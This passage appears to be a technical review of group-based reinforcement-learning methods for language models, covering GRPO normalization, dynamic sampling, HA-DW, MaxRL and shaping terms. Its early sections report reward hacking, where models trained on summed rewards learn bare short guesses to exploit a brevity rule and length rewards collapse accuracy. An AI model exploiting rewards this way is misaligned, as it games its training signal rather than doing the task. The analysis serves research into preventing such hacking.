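PAPO still relies on the judge being right. When all eight answers are correct and the judge marks one down by mistake, that answer gets an advantage of −2.65. Such mistakes seem fairly rare, since on correct answers the judge matched the majority of three human graders 94.6% of the time. When Tan and colleagues replaced the judge's scores with random ones and kept the same normalization, the model did worse than with plain GRPO. When they rewarded length among correct answers, accuracy reached 47.0% and then fell to 40.5%. When they rewarded length across the whole group, it ended at 1.7%.

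Hacking can also occur when every score is accurate. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) combined a reward for correctness with simple rules instead of a learned judge. One rule rewarded answers shorter than 200 tokens, and another rewarded negative final answers, which are correct for only about 5% of the problems. The table shows how many problems Qwen3-4B solved at least once in four attempts.

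| Training reward | With the brevity rule | With the negative-answer rule |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 63.4% |
| Sum, GRPO | 22.0% | 4.1% |
| Sum, without the division | 21.2% | 3.9% |
| Each score normalized separately | 21.7% | 2.1% |
| Extra reward only if correct | 58.1% | 63.2% |

Under the brevity rule, the three failed methods trained the model to give bare guesses of about nine tokens. The division had no scoring error to amplify here, and removing the division did not help. The problem is the sum, which gives the same reward to a short wrong answer as to a long correct one, and short answers are easier to produce. Li, Woo and colleagues prove that in a simplified model with three possible actions, GRPO then converges on the easier reward from any starting point. In their simulations, the exact policy gradient, which doesn't use groups, does the same.

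Giving correctness 90% of the weight fixed the problem for the 4-billion-parameter model under the negative-answer rule, but not under the brevity rule, and it failed under both rules for a smaller model. Normalization can contribute to these failures, because when every answer in a group is wrong, the division cancels a small coefficient.

The method in the last row of the table rewards brevity only when the answer is correct. It keeps the standard-deviation division, yet models trained with it solved nearly as many problems as those trained on correctness alone, with answers 44% shorter. Like PAPO, it requires choosing one score to prioritize. Li, Woo and colleagues train briefly on each score alone and pick the one that changes the model least. This identified correctness in all their tests, but they acknowledge that a small change does not guarantee a trustworthy score.

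## Discarding unanimous groups and the bias it leaves (March 2025 to 2026)

Under a pass/fail reward, every advantage in a unanimous group is zero, so the trainer generates and checks a whole group of answers that provide no learning signal.

### How often groups are unanimous

The answers are independent, so all G pass with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G. The share of unanimous groups is therefore

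p^G + (1 − p)^G.

A group of eight responses has a less than 1% chance of being unanimous if the model solves the prompt half the time, a 43% chance if it solves it 10% of the time, and a 92% chance if it solves it 1% of the time.

Bay and Yearick applied the formula to the success rates recorded in Big-Math. They estimate that 59% of groups would be unanimous with four answers per prompt, 44% with eight, 32% with sixteen and 17% with sixty-four. Drawing groups of eight from the recorded attempts gave 43%, close to the formula's 44%. They also count 11.2% of the problems as unanimous at any group size, because the model solved them in all of its 64 attempts or in none. That figure is probably too high, since a model with a 1% success rate on a problem fails all 64 attempts about half the time.

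In the *DAPO* run, the number of prompts with only correct answers kept rising as the model improved, so fewer prompts contributed to each update. *DAPO* argues that this makes the gradient smaller and noisier.

### Dynamic sampling

DAPO's remedy, which its developers call dynamic sampling, works as follows.

1. Draw a batch of prompts and sample G answers to each. DAPO used 512 prompts and 16 answers.
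2. Check the answers and delete every group in which all are correct or all are wrong.
3. Add the remaining groups to a buffer. If the buffer is not yet full, go back to the first step with new prompts.
4. Once it is full, compute the advantages and update the model.

In the published ablation, dynamic sampling raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 42% to 50%, the largest gain from any of DAPO's changes. The developers added it on top of all the others, so the figure doesn't show what it would do alone. Dynamic sampling requires more sampled answers per update, but the developers report that total training time hardly changed, because generation time depends mostly on the longest answers and the model needed fewer updates.

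Discarding unanimous groups and refilling the batch changes its mix of prompts. Suppose half of the prompts have a success rate of 50% and half have one of 10%. With groups of eight responses, the filter keeps 99% of the first kind and 57% of the second, so the harder prompts make up only 36% of the final batch. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that this biases DAPO's training toward a narrow band of medium difficulty.

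The objection is right about the batch but not about the expected update. Let d(x) be the chance of drawing prompt x, M(x) the share of its groups that are mixed, and g(x) its average update over all groups, counting unanimous ones as zero. Its mixed groups then have an average update of g(x)/M(x), and the average over the filtered batch is

Σ d(x) M(x) · (g(x)/M(x)) / Z = Σ d(x) g(x) / Z,

where Z is the overall share of groups kept. M(x) cancels. Harder prompts appear less often, but each surviving group has a larger update on average, by exactly the factor needed to make up for it. Only the constant 1/Z remains, and it acts like a higher learning rate. Dynamic sampling therefore reduces noise without changing what training maximizes, at least when the reward is purely pass/fail. (DAPO's reward also includes a length penalty, and its filter looks only at correctness, so it can discard groups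 that still had some signal.)

*Reinforce-Ada* is more convincing when it points out that the filter doesn't help the model learn from hard prompts, because a prompt whose answers all fail contributes nothing whether the trainer keeps or deletes the group. Its method adapts the number of samples to each prompt instead of using one group size for all, and it can run alongside DAPO's filter.

*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that dynamic sampling with groups of eight increased the training objective but not task performance. Dynamic sampling discards whole groups, so it cannot remove a prompt's correct answers and leave only the inferior ones, which the paper suggests may happen. The higher objective is weak evidence of learning, since removing groups that contribute zero can raise the average even if the model learns nothing.

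### The baseline in mixed groups

In January 2026, Yang, Chen and colleagues argued in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* that group-based training has a more basic flaw. Looking only at mixed groups, the ones that produce an update, they compared the mean-centred advantage with the advantage computed from the exact success rate p. In these groups, the mean reward overestimates p on hard prompts and underestimates it on easy ones.

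The derivation takes only a few lines. Over all groups, the group mean averages p. All-fail groups contribute nothing to this average, and all-pass groups contribute p^G. The rest comes from mixed groups, which make up a share M = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G of the total. The average group mean among them is therefore

(p − p^G) / M.

For p = 0.1 and G = 8, this is 0.1/0.57, or about 0.176. Deleting the groups with no successes makes the average of the remaining groups higher than the model's true success rate. When p is below 1/G, the mean of every mixed group is higher than p, because even one success makes the mean at least 1/G.

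A correct answer gets an average advantage of 0.7875 instead of 0.9. The answer itself adds 1/8 to its group's mean and the other seven answers add 0.0875 on average, which makes the mean 0.2125 and the advantage 0.7875. This is 7/8 of 0.9, so the shortfall is the harmless factor (G − 1)/G, which would be there even if the trainer discarded nothing. Subtracting 0.176 from 1 gives 0.824, which is too high because 0.176 is the average over all mixed groups, and a group that contains a particular correct answer has a higher mean on average.

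On this prompt, discarding unanimous groups affects the wrong answers. Their advantage would average −0.0875 if all groups were kept, but it averages −0.168 among mixed groups. Measured against the exact success rate, it would be −0.1. The table uses the formulas in the revised version of the paper, for groups of eight.

| Success rate | Mean in mixed groups | Correct answer, exact p | Correct answer, mixed groups | Wrong answer, exact p | Wrong answer, mixed groups |
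|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.149 | 0.95 | 0.83 | −0.05 | −0.15 |
| 10% | 0.176 | 0.90 | 0.79 | −0.10 | −0.17 |
| 50% | 0.500 | 0.50 | 0.44 | −0.50 | −0.44 |
| 90% | 0.824 | 0.10 | 0.17 | −0.90 | −0.79 |

Yang and colleagues extend the result to advantages divided by the standard deviation. At a success rate of 10%, a correct answer in a mixed group of eight gets an average advantage of 2.10, compared with 3 if the advantage were computed from the exact success rate. The gap arises because a small group limits how large the advantage can be after the division. Discarding is again not the cause, since nearly every group that contains a correct answer to such a prompt is mixed anyway.

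They also looked for the bias in data. From each of two mathematics datasets, they selected 50 prompts for which exactly one of eight answers was correct, then sampled 128 answers to each prompt. The group mean had overstated the success rate on 24 of the prompts from MATH and 15 of those from DAPO's training set, so for most prompts it was not too high. This result does little to confirm the theorem, but it doesn't contradict it either, because the theorem averages over the groups that a prompt of known difficulty might produce, whereas the test selects prompts by the result of a single group.

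### When the bias reaches the update

The original abstract calls the group-relative advantage "inherently biased". The revised paper states that the error averages to zero when unanimous groups are included, and describes the finding as a conditional bias within mixed groups. This is a large concession because ordinary trainers include unanimous groups. Even when a trainer skips such a group, the group adds zero to the batch, just as it would have with its zero advantages. The unbiasedness proof therefore applies to ordinary training, since it covers the average over all groups.

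Even within mixed groups, the average update on a hard prompt is too large, not too small as the theorem seems to imply. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model may learn too little from hard prompts and exploit easy ones too much, but an update depends on how many correct answers a group contains as well as on their advantages. At p = 0.1, correct answers make up 17.6% of the answers in mixed groups instead of 10%, which more than offsets their lower advantages. The average update over all groups is 0.875 times the true gradient. Unanimous groups contribute zero, so the 57% of groups that are mixed must average 0.875/0.57, or 1.54, times the true gradient. The figure at p = 0.9 is also 1.54, so the average update doesn't favour easy prompts over hard ones.

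Using the exact success rate p as the baseline only in mixed groups would bring the expected update closer to the true gradient, but it would weight prompts differently depending on their difficulty. At p = 0.1, each answer in an all-fail group should have an advantage of −0.1, and skipping the group loses that contribution. The expected update would be 0.95 of the true gradient at p = 0.1 and 0.99 at p = 0.5, whereas the group mean gives 0.875 at both. The apparent error in the group mean therefore helps keep the weights equal when unanimous groups contribute nothing.

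The conditional bias does matter if the trainer replaces a unanimous group with another group *for the same prompt*. Every prompt then contributes one mixed group, however rarely its groups are mixed, so M no longer cancels. With mean-centring and groups of eight, the weight on ∇p becomes 0.875/M.

| Success rate | Unanimous groups kept as zeros | Same prompt resampled until mixed |
|---|---|---|
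| 50% | 0.875 | 0.88 |
| 10% or 90% | 0.875 | 1.54 |
| 5% or 95% | 0.875 | 2.60 |
| 1% or 99% | 0.875 | 11.3 |

This reweighting is much stronger than that of GRPO's division, which at the same group size only raises the weight from 1.86 at 50% to 2.61 at 1%. For very hard prompts, M is roughly Gp, so the weight grows like 1/p, as it does when training maximizes log p. It grows just as fast for prompts that the model almost always solves.

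DAPO avoids this by refilling with new prompts. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, however, the run labelled DAPO gave each prompt its own parameter and resampled unanimous groups instead of replacing them with new prompts. It improved on the hardest quarter of the prompts faster than GRPO or Dr. GRPO did, but used 3.5 times as many samples. Some of that speed must come from the extra weight on hard prompts, which DAPO's procedure does not give them.

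### HA-DW

Yang and colleagues' proposed correction is History-Aware Adaptive Difficulty Weighting (HA-DW). It keeps a running estimate C of the model's accuracy across recent batches, which adapts faster when accuracy has been changing a lot. It then compares each group's success rate, k/G, with C and multiplies the advantages by

λ · exp(±|k/G − C|),

where λ is a constant. On prompts harder than C, the sign is positive for correct answers and negative for wrong ones. On easier prompts the signs are reversed, so the method reinforces routine successes less and penalizes rare mistakes more.

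In a group with one success in eight, when C is 0.5 and λ is 1.3, the success's GRPO advantage rises from 2.65 to 5.00 and each failure's shrinks from −0.38 to −0.34. The advantages in the group no longer sum to zero.

The researchers trained three models on the MATH training questions with groups of eight answers, adding HA-DW to GRPO, DAPO and GSPO. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that clips whole answers instead of tokens. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

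| Model | GRPO | With HA-DW | GSPO | With HA-DW | DAPO | With HA-DW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 46.5 | 48.7 | 47.1 | 49.2 | 46.8 | 49.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.6 | 52.5 | 50.2 | 51.7 | 50.7 | 53.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.7 | 27.1 | 24.9 | 25.8 | 26.5 | 28.1 |

Accuracy on two programming benchmarks also rose in all nine comparisons. Over five runs of Qwen3-4B with GRPO, each mathematics benchmark improved by 1.4 to 3.2 points, with p-values below 0.01, so the gains are unlikely to be due to chance. HA-DW makes answers somewhat longer, but it still scored higher (48.0 versus 46.5) when both methods had the same budget of generated tokens.

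It is much less clear that HA-DW works by removing a bias. The published settings list filtering as switched off in every run, including those labelled DAPO, so unanimous groups stayed in the batch as zeros. The conditional bias therefore had no effect on the expected update.

Larger groups provide another test of whether error in the baseline holds the model back. Going from eight answers to sixteen cuts that error at p = 0.1 from 0.076 to 0.023. GRPO with sixteen answers averaged 47.0, only half a point above GRPO with eight, while HA-DW with eight reached 48.7. If the error were holding the model back, doubling the group should have recovered much of HA-DW's gain, even apart from the benefit of reduced noise.

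The correction also doesn't match the error it targets. The bias changes sign at a success rate of one half, but HA-DW changes sign at C. When Yang and colleagues fixed the threshold at 0.5, accuracy averaged 47.8, slightly below the 48.1 and 48.0 they got at 0.4 and 0.6. The bias shrinks as groups grow, but group size G affects the multiplier only through the observed success rate. At λ = 1 the average was 47.4, so more than half of the 2.2-point gain depends on enlarging every advantage by 30%, which cannot correct an error that differs between hard and easy prompts. Their theorem guarantees a smaller bias only for λ within a range that depends on the prompt and the answer, but training uses one value throughout.

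Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, offer a different way to understand the method. They describe HA-DW, along with some twenty other advantage formulas, by how much weight it gives to prompts of each difficulty and how it divides that weight between encouraging successes and discouraging failures. From their expressions, the weight on ∇p in a large group without the standard-deviation division is

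λ · ((1 − p) · exp(C − p) + p · exp(p − C)).

With C = 0.5, this is λ at a success rate of 50% and 1.41λ at both 10% and 90%. HA-DW therefore changes the objective, and at this setting it favours easy prompts as much as hard ones. A higher C favours hard prompts more than easy ones. Most of the learning signal comes from encouraging successes on hard prompts and from discouraging mistakes on easy ones.

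Changes of this kind can help even when there is no bias to remove. Decugis and colleagues varied the two properties separately in models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. On competitive programming problems, the formulas that concentrated on success rates between 25% and 40% solved the most problems within 100 attempts. The models' outputs became less random with extra weight on successes and more random with extra weight on failures. *F-GRPO* reduces the weight on easy prompts because small groups often miss rare correct solutions and so reinforce only the common ones. With GRPO on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it raised the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts from 64.1% to 70.3%.

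*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) builds a similar change into dynamic sampling, amplifying the advantages of correct answers to hard prompts because they are difficult to sample. The justification doesn't depend on a claim about bias, but the method relies on the rare answers rewarded as correct actually being correct. When Yang and colleagues flipped the rewards on some hard prompts, HA-DW's lead over GRPO shrank from 2.2 points to 0.6.

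## Whether to keep, move or drop the division (2025 to October 2026)

HA-DW multiplies advantages that GRPO has already divided by the group's standard deviation, σ. The evidence so far gives little reason to keep that division. The best argument for it is that it may speed up training.

### A step size for each prompt

Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, start from a general rule for choosing step sizes. A gradient gives the slope of the objective at one point, so a long step can overshoot if the slope changes quickly. This rate of change is called the curvature, and if it never exceeds L, then 1/L is a standard safe step size. When a model nearly always solves or nearly always fails a prompt, the success rate p is close to 1 or 0 and curves very little, so the trainer can safely take a longer step. Those prompts also have a small σ, so dividing by σ lengthens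 the step where it is safe to do so.

The proof covers a much simpler learner than a language model. Each question has one correct answer in a fixed list, and the learner gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(x · θ), where x is a fixed feature vector and θ holds the parameters. At every step the trainer picks a question at random and uses the exact gradient of its success rate p, so there are no groups and no sampling noise. GRPO then differs from the plain policy gradient only in dividing by σ = √(p(1 − p)).

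In this setting the curvature of p is at most 4X²σ², where X measures the size of the features. Suppose there are n questions and one of them starts with success rate p₀. Without the division, the smallest squared gradient on that question over T steps is at most

2n(1 − p₀)X² / T.

With the division, the bound is the same expression multiplied by

C = (5/2) · (average σ over the run).

GRPO therefore has the better guarantee when C is below 1, which means the average σ is below 0.4. A prompt's σ is 0.4 when the model solves it 20% or 80% of the time. The two proofs also use different step sizes, 1/X² without the division and 2/(5X²σ) with it, which are equal when σ = 0.4. The better guarantee thus comes from taking longer steps on prompts that the model solves less than 20% or more than 80% of the time.

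For the comparison, Ge and colleagues also assume that the features of different questions are orthogonal, so a step on one question leaves the others unchanged. This assumption removes the conflicts between prompts that make the arcsine objective differ from average accuracy. The theorem can explain why the division might speed up learning, but it can't be used to decide which prompt to favor when their updates conflict.

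The argument also doesn't single out the standard deviation. The curvature bound is proportional to σ², which, taken literally, implies dividing by the variance. Ge and colleagues get σ from a second bound, which holds over the whole distance a step can cover. But another lemma in the paper limits how fast σ² can change, and it seems to imply that a small enough step divided by σ² is also safe, with a better guarantee on very lopsided prompts.

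Measurements on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B partly supported the assumptions. The correlation between a prompt's reward variance and a stand-in for its curvature was 0.41 at the same checkpoint and about zero across different checkpoints. Gradients from different prompts were nearly at right angles at first but overlapped more during training.

### Gains at 1.5 billion parameters, none at 7 billion

Ge and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on an easy and a hard part of GSM8K, and a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH problems. They used eight answers per prompt and three random seeds. The table gives final accuracy in per cent. The last column gives accuracy on the training prompts, averaged over the final three evaluations.

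| Divisor | GSM8K, easy (1.5B) | GSM8K, hard (1.5B) | MATH level 2 (1.5B) | MATH training prompts (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group's σ (GRPO) | 97.2 | 87.1 | 58.3 | 85.9 |
| One σ for the batch | 96.1 | 85.3 | 55.7 | 85.4 |
| None | 95.1 | 84.2 | 54.1 | 86.1 |
| Group's σ, with IS-GRPO sampling | – | – | – | 87.1 |

At the smaller size, the three methods' results overlapped for the first 100 steps. Between steps 100 and 300, the prompts' success rates spread out, and GRPO's lead over training without the division grew to about 3 points on the easy problems and 7 on the hard ones. By step 500, the lead had shrunk to 2.1 and 2.9 points. All runs used the learning rate that worked best without the division, so the tuning did not favour GRPO.

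The lead is probably real, but it isn't clear that curvature explains it. C was already below 1 during the first 100 steps, when the methods performed alike. With eight answers, 1/σ lies between 2.0 and 3.0 in every mixed group, so the division can favour one prompt over another by a factor of at most 1.5. The optimizer, AdamW, largely cancels any factor that all prompts share, so the division would have to produce the 7-point gap mostly through this rather mild reweighting.

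The 7-billion-parameter model solved 68% of its training prompts before training began. The first three methods in the table ended within 0.7 points of one another, and the standard deviation between seeds was 0.6. Ge and colleagues think the remaining unsolved prompts were too few and too similar for the division to help. In a separate run on harder problems, the same model scored about 6 points higher on AMC competition problems with GRPO than without the division. That comparison used one seed and a small test, so it is only weak support for their explanation.

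### Sampling prompts by their standard deviation

The last row of the table belongs to IS-GRPO, which Ge and colleagues designed to keep the longer steps without changing the objective. It draws question i with a probability proportional to σᵢ and still divides the question's gradient by σᵢ. The expected update is then proportional to

Σ σᵢ · (∇pᵢ / σᵢ) = Σ ∇pᵢ,

which is the gradient of average accuracy. A prompt with a 50% success rate has 2.3 times the σ of one with a 5% success rate, so the trainer draws it 2.3 times as often, and the division makes up for the difference. Ge and colleagues prove a convergence guarantee for this method that doesn't require prompts to be at right angles.

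In practice, the trainer has to estimate σᵢ. It starts each prompt's estimate at 0.5 and, each time it draws the prompt, moves the estimate a tenth of the way toward the new group's standard deviation. An answer's advantage still depends on the other answers in its group through the group's mean and standard deviation, and earlier groups now influence whether the trainer draws the prompt.

This version no longer cancels exactly. All eight responses to a hard prompt often get the same reward, so the tracked σ settles too low. At a 5% success rate, it averages about 0.12 instead of 0.22. The division is also weaker in small groups than in the theory. Together, these effects make a point of accuracy at 5% count about a third as much as a point at 50%. Practical IS-GRPO therefore gives more weight to prompts of medium difficulty, the opposite of GRPO's bias.

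IS-GRPO led training without the division by 3.5 points at step 50 and finished one point ahead. Ge and colleagues attribute the early lead to the trainer no longer drawing solved prompts, but that doesn't fit the published update rule. A prompt that passes every time needs seven draws before its estimate falls by half, and by step 50 the trainer had drawn the average prompt only about three times. The standard deviation between seeds was 2.3 points at that stage, so the early lead may be mostly luck.

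### One standard deviation for the whole batch

Other methods change the divisor. The table shows the learning signal for a correct answer in two groups of eight, one with a single correct answer and one with four. The batch-wide divisor assumes a batch with equal numbers of these two kinds of group.

| Divisor | Lone success | Success in an even split | Other answers that matter |
|---|---|---|---|
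| None | 0.875 | 0.50 | Its group, through the mean |
| Group's σ | 2.65 | 1.00 | Its group, through the mean and σ |
| Batch's σ | 2.06 | 1.18 | Its group, through the mean; the whole batch, through σ |
| Group's mean | 7.00 | 1.00 | Its group, through the mean |

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed two forms of the batch-wide divisor in *REINFORCE++*. The first subtracts the mean of the whole batch and divides by the batch's standard deviation, so it can work with a single answer per prompt. Every correct answer in a pass/fail batch then gets the same advantage, whether its prompt is hard or easy, and even a group whose answers all pass or all fail contributes a learning signal. The second form, meant for harder reasoning tasks, subtracts the group mean, then divides by the standard deviation of all the resulting advantages in the batch.

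The second form keeps the 1.75-to-1 ratio between the two successes in the table, as training without the division does. With a large batch, the divisor hardly depends on any one answer, so it acts like a learning rate and doesn't change the objective. But that learning rate changes during training. If unanimous groups come to make up half of the batch, the standard deviation falls by a factor of √2 and every nonzero advantage grows by 41%.

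Moving the division from the group to the batch removes the bias between prompts but can still magnify a weak signal when the data is easy. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of common reinforcement-learning techniques, tested the effect of the standard deviation in a batch-level calculation that had proved unstable. On an easy training set, the rewards soon became nearly uniform, so the standard deviation shrank and dividing by it made the updates too large. Removing the division made training more stable.

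Hu and colleagues report mostly favourable results. On a chat benchmark, the first form scored 46.7 with one answer per prompt, and GRPO scored 46.8 with four. After training on just 30 competition problems, GRPO scored 95.0% on those problems and the first form 71.0%. On the following year's problems, GRPO scored 0% and the first form 2.5% with one attempt per problem, and 0.4% and 40.0% with 16 attempts. On mathematics with a Python tool, the second form averaged 24.1% and GRPO 22.6%.

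None of these experiments isolates the effect of the divisor. The first form also replaces the group mean with the batch mean, and the second uses a different penalty for drifting from the reference model. Hu and colleagues warn that GRPO's advantages explode when σ approaches zero, but in a group of eight their size cannot exceed 2.65, however close the rewards are.

### Prompts of similar difficulty

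Durian, a method for models that reason about images, shares the standard deviation among similar prompts. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Multi-Modal LLMs Reasoning via Difficulty-Aware Group Normalization*, divide each batch's prompts into bins twice, once into three bins by the visual complexity of their images and once by the model's average confidence in its answers. Each bin has one standard deviation, computed from all its rewards. The final advantage is a weighted sum of the ordinary GRPO advantage and two others, one computed with each set of bins.

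An answer's learning signal now depends on many more samples. The other answers in its group affect it through the group mean, GRPO's own σ and the confidence that decides the bin. Answers to other prompts in the same bins affect it through the shared divisors, and the rest of the batch helps set the boundaries between bins.

Li and colleagues want to stop nearly unanimous groups from getting too much weight. They reject simply dropping the division because they think that would lose distinctions between the answers in a group. But the division scales all the advantages in a group by one factor, which can't add or remove such distinctions.

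Matching prompts more closely by success rate would also bring back the weighting they object to. If every prompt in a bin had the same success rate p, the shared divisor would approach √(p(1 − p)). The same happens in a very large GRPO group, where the reweighting is strongest. Bins that mix easy and hard prompts avoid this, but only because their divisors are closer to the batch-wide one.

With Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 2,100 geometry problems, Durian raised average accuracy on five benchmarks from 56.9% to 59.2% when added to GRPO, and from 57.3% to 59.3% when added to DAPO. The paper's headline gain of 11.3% is measured against the untrained model, which scored 53.3%. The main comparison doesn't include runs without the division or with a single batch-wide divisor, so simpler changes might have done as well.

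### Dividing by the group mean

MaxRL divides by the group's mean reward instead of σ. In a mixed group of G answers with k successes, each correct answer gets an advantage of G/k − 1 and each wrong answer gets −1. A wrong answer's advantage no longer depends on how many other answers succeeded, as long as at least one did. But a correct answer's advantage depends on the number of successes more strongly than it does with σ. In a group of eight, it falls from 7 when one answer is correct to 0.14 when seven are.

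*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* derives the objective exactly for any group size. The weight on ∇p is

(1 − (1 − p)^(G − 1)) / p.

For a group of eight, MaxRL's weight is 6.8 at a success rate of 1%, 5.2 at 10%, 2.0 at 50% and 1.1 at 90%. GRPO's weights at the same group size are 2.6, 2.3, 1.9 and 2.3, so MaxRL puts much more weight on hard prompts and drops the extra weight that GRPO gives easy ones. Larger groups bring MaxRL's weight closer to 1/p, so sampling more answers changes the objective here too, but moves it toward log p, which MaxRL is designed to maximize.

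The same gradient is also a sum over j from 1 to G − 1, in which each term is 1/j times the gradient of the chance of at least one success in j attempts. MaxRL should therefore do well when a model gets many attempts. In seven of eight tests with Qwen3 models, the MaxRL-trained model beat both the starting model and the GRPO-trained one when each had many attempts. The GRPO-trained model needed 2.3 to 19.2 times as many samples to reach the same success rate, assuming a perfect checker picks out the correct answer.

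MaxRL was designed for pass/fail rewards, and its divisor, the group's mean reward, doesn't work well with other kinds. Adding 10 to every reward would shrink the advantages almost to zero, and a negative mean would reverse the direction of the update. GRPO avoids both problems because it divides by the standard deviation, which is never negative and doesn't change when every reward shifts by the same amount.

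### Larger comparisons

Two AI companies compared a group σ, a batch-wide σ and no division in their own training, and both found little difference. *Magistral* (2025), the report on Mistral's first reasoning models, found no significant effect on test performance or on the growth of answer length. Dr. GRPO's original experiment removed both of GRPO's divisors at once, so it could not separate their effects on answer length. *Magistral* tested σ separately, with tokens pooled across each group in place of GRPO's length division, and σ apparently had little to do with longer answers. Mistral chose to normalize over minibatches.

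In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) ran a larger study at Meta with an 8-billion-parameter model and mathematics problems. They fitted an S-shaped curve to each run's accuracy on held-out problems to estimate the accuracy it would reach with unlimited compute. The three normalizations performed similarly. The team chose the batch-wide version because it was marginally better and had a sounder theoretical basis, and a follow-up test with runs of 16,000 GPU-hours supported the choice. Hu and colleagues cite this study as confirming that batch-wide scaling is superior, which overstates a nearly tied result.

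The margin of error for the ceiling was about 0.02, based on three repeated runs. By comparison, computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The follow-up test may also understate the effect of dividing by the group's σ, because the recipe permanently removed any prompt that the model had solved at least 90% of the time, and GRPO gives extra weight to those easy prompts.

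At the other end of the scale, *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (October 2026) compared four variants on GSM8K using a one-billion-parameter model. Their average accuracies ranged from 49.7% to 53.7%, while two seeds of the same variant differed by up to 1.8 points. Dr. GRPO's narrow lead also rests on a single seed of the standard run. Tripling the learning rate hurt accuracy far more than the choice of variant did, with accuracy peaking at step 30 and then falling by about ten points.

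Those runs lasted 80 steps, enough to cover about 40% of the training questions once. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* trained a smaller model on the same dataset. GRPO and RLOO peaked after about ten passes through the data, and MaxRL overtook them only after about thirty, so a short test would have led to the wrong choice of method for a long run.

### What accuracy can settle

In comparisons with pass/fail rewards and groups of eight or sixteen, the choice of divisor usually changes single-attempt accuracy by no more than a few points, and the better method varies with the model, the data and the length of training. Ge and colleagues' results at 1.5 billion parameters are the best evidence for keeping the group's σ, but the larger studies at Mistral and Meta found no comparable benefit. Small differences are roughly what one would expect, because the division can change the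 relative weights of mixed groups of eight by a factor of at most 1.5, and the optimizer cancels most of the remaining effect.

Methods that tie on accuracy can still differ in other ways. Most of MaxRL's advantage did not show up in single-attempt accuracy, which also barely reflected the overconfidence that the division causes in forecasters. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) found that dropping the division raised Llama-3.1-8B's score for expressing its uncertainty faithfully by 0.06 on average. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* reports that the division can move the point where training settles by up to 0.19 when the reward itself depends on the group.

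The case for dropping the division is stronger when rewards are graded, because the division erases the size of the gaps between scores. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports a diagnostic run in which mean-centred advantages multiplied by 6 raised the reward faster than GRPO's advantages did, and to a higher peak. The constant also changes the size of the updates, so the run doesn't isolate the effect of dropping the division, and a higher training reward doesn't necessarily mean a better model.

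*Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training language models, drops the division for its search agent, whose rewards are noisy and include partial credit. But it keeps GRPO's division by response length, because the agent's searches run from 30,000 to 100,000 tokens and the longest would dominate the update if the divisor were constant.

But dropping the division can also fail badly, even when average accuracy barely changes. *GDPO* (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 models to call software tools, with one reward for correctness and another for the required format. Without the division, average accuracy fell from 30.2% to 29.3%, while the share of correctly formatted outputs fell from 76% to zero, averaged over five runs. A plausible reason is that the responses in some groups differ only in format. The division enlarges that small difference in reward, whereas mean-centring alone leaves it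 small relative to differences in correctness elsewhere in the batch. The paper's own method normalizes the two rewards separately before adding them, and reached 32.8% accuracy with 81% of outputs correctly formatted.

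## Shaping terms in groups where every answer fails (July to September 2026)

Dividing by the standard deviation helped in the tool-calling runs of *GDPO* because it enlarged a small difference in reward. The same enlargement can ruin a model when failed attempts differ only by a small extra reward.

Designers add extra rewards, called shaping terms, because success can be rare. An agent may take 50 steps in a simulated house and receive a single pass or fail at the end. If every attempt in its group fails, the agent learns nothing from them. A small reward for partial progress, a correct format or a short answer gives the trainer a way to rank the failed attempts.

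A small coefficient seems to make this safe. Yu (2026), in *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*, studies the reward

r = outcome − λ · min(length/512, 1),

where the outcome is 1 or 0 and length is in characters. With λ = 0.3, a correct answer earns at least 0.7 and a wrong one earns less than zero, so no wrong answer can outrank a correct one. The penalty changes a model's average reward by at most λ, and it affects the ordinary policy gradient in proportion to λ. A cautious designer would therefore expect a tenfold smaller coefficient to have a tenfold smaller effect.

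### How the coefficient cancels

In July 2026, Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, showed why this expectation fails under GRPO. Suppose every attempt in a group fails, and attempt i earns C + λsᵢ, where C is the reward for failing and sᵢ is its shaping score. GRPO's advantages don't depend on the offset or scale of a group's rewards, so C and λ drop out:

Aᵢ = (sᵢ − s̄) / σₛ,

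where s̄ and σₛ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's shaping scores.

Yu describes an all-fail group whose rewards run from −0.30 to −0.05. Five evenly spaced rewards over that range give the best response an advantage of about 1.41 with division by the group's standard deviation and 0.125 without it, close to the paper's figures of 1.4 and 0.12.

| λ | Rewards, longest to shortest answer | Standard deviation | Shortest answer, mean-centred | Shortest answer, with the division |
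|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.30 to −0.05 | 0.088 | +0.125 | +1.41 |
| 0.03 | −0.030 to −0.005 | 0.0088 | +0.0125 | +1.41 |

In a group of five with two correct answers and no length penalty, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.22 with division by the standard deviation and 0.6 without it. GRPO, which divides, reinforces the shortest failure in the all-failure group more strongly than a correct answer in this one. With mean-centring alone, that failure gets about a fifth of the correct answer's advantage.

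The coefficient λ cancels only when the shaping term supplies nearly all of the group's spread in reward. Wang's agents also lose 0.1 for each invalid action, and if that penalty varies much more than the shaping term, it determines the advantages instead. The coefficient matters when the two spreads are similar, or when λσₛ is no larger than the small constant that the code adds to σ (0.000001 in Wang's runs). If all the shaping scores are equal, the advantages are still zero.

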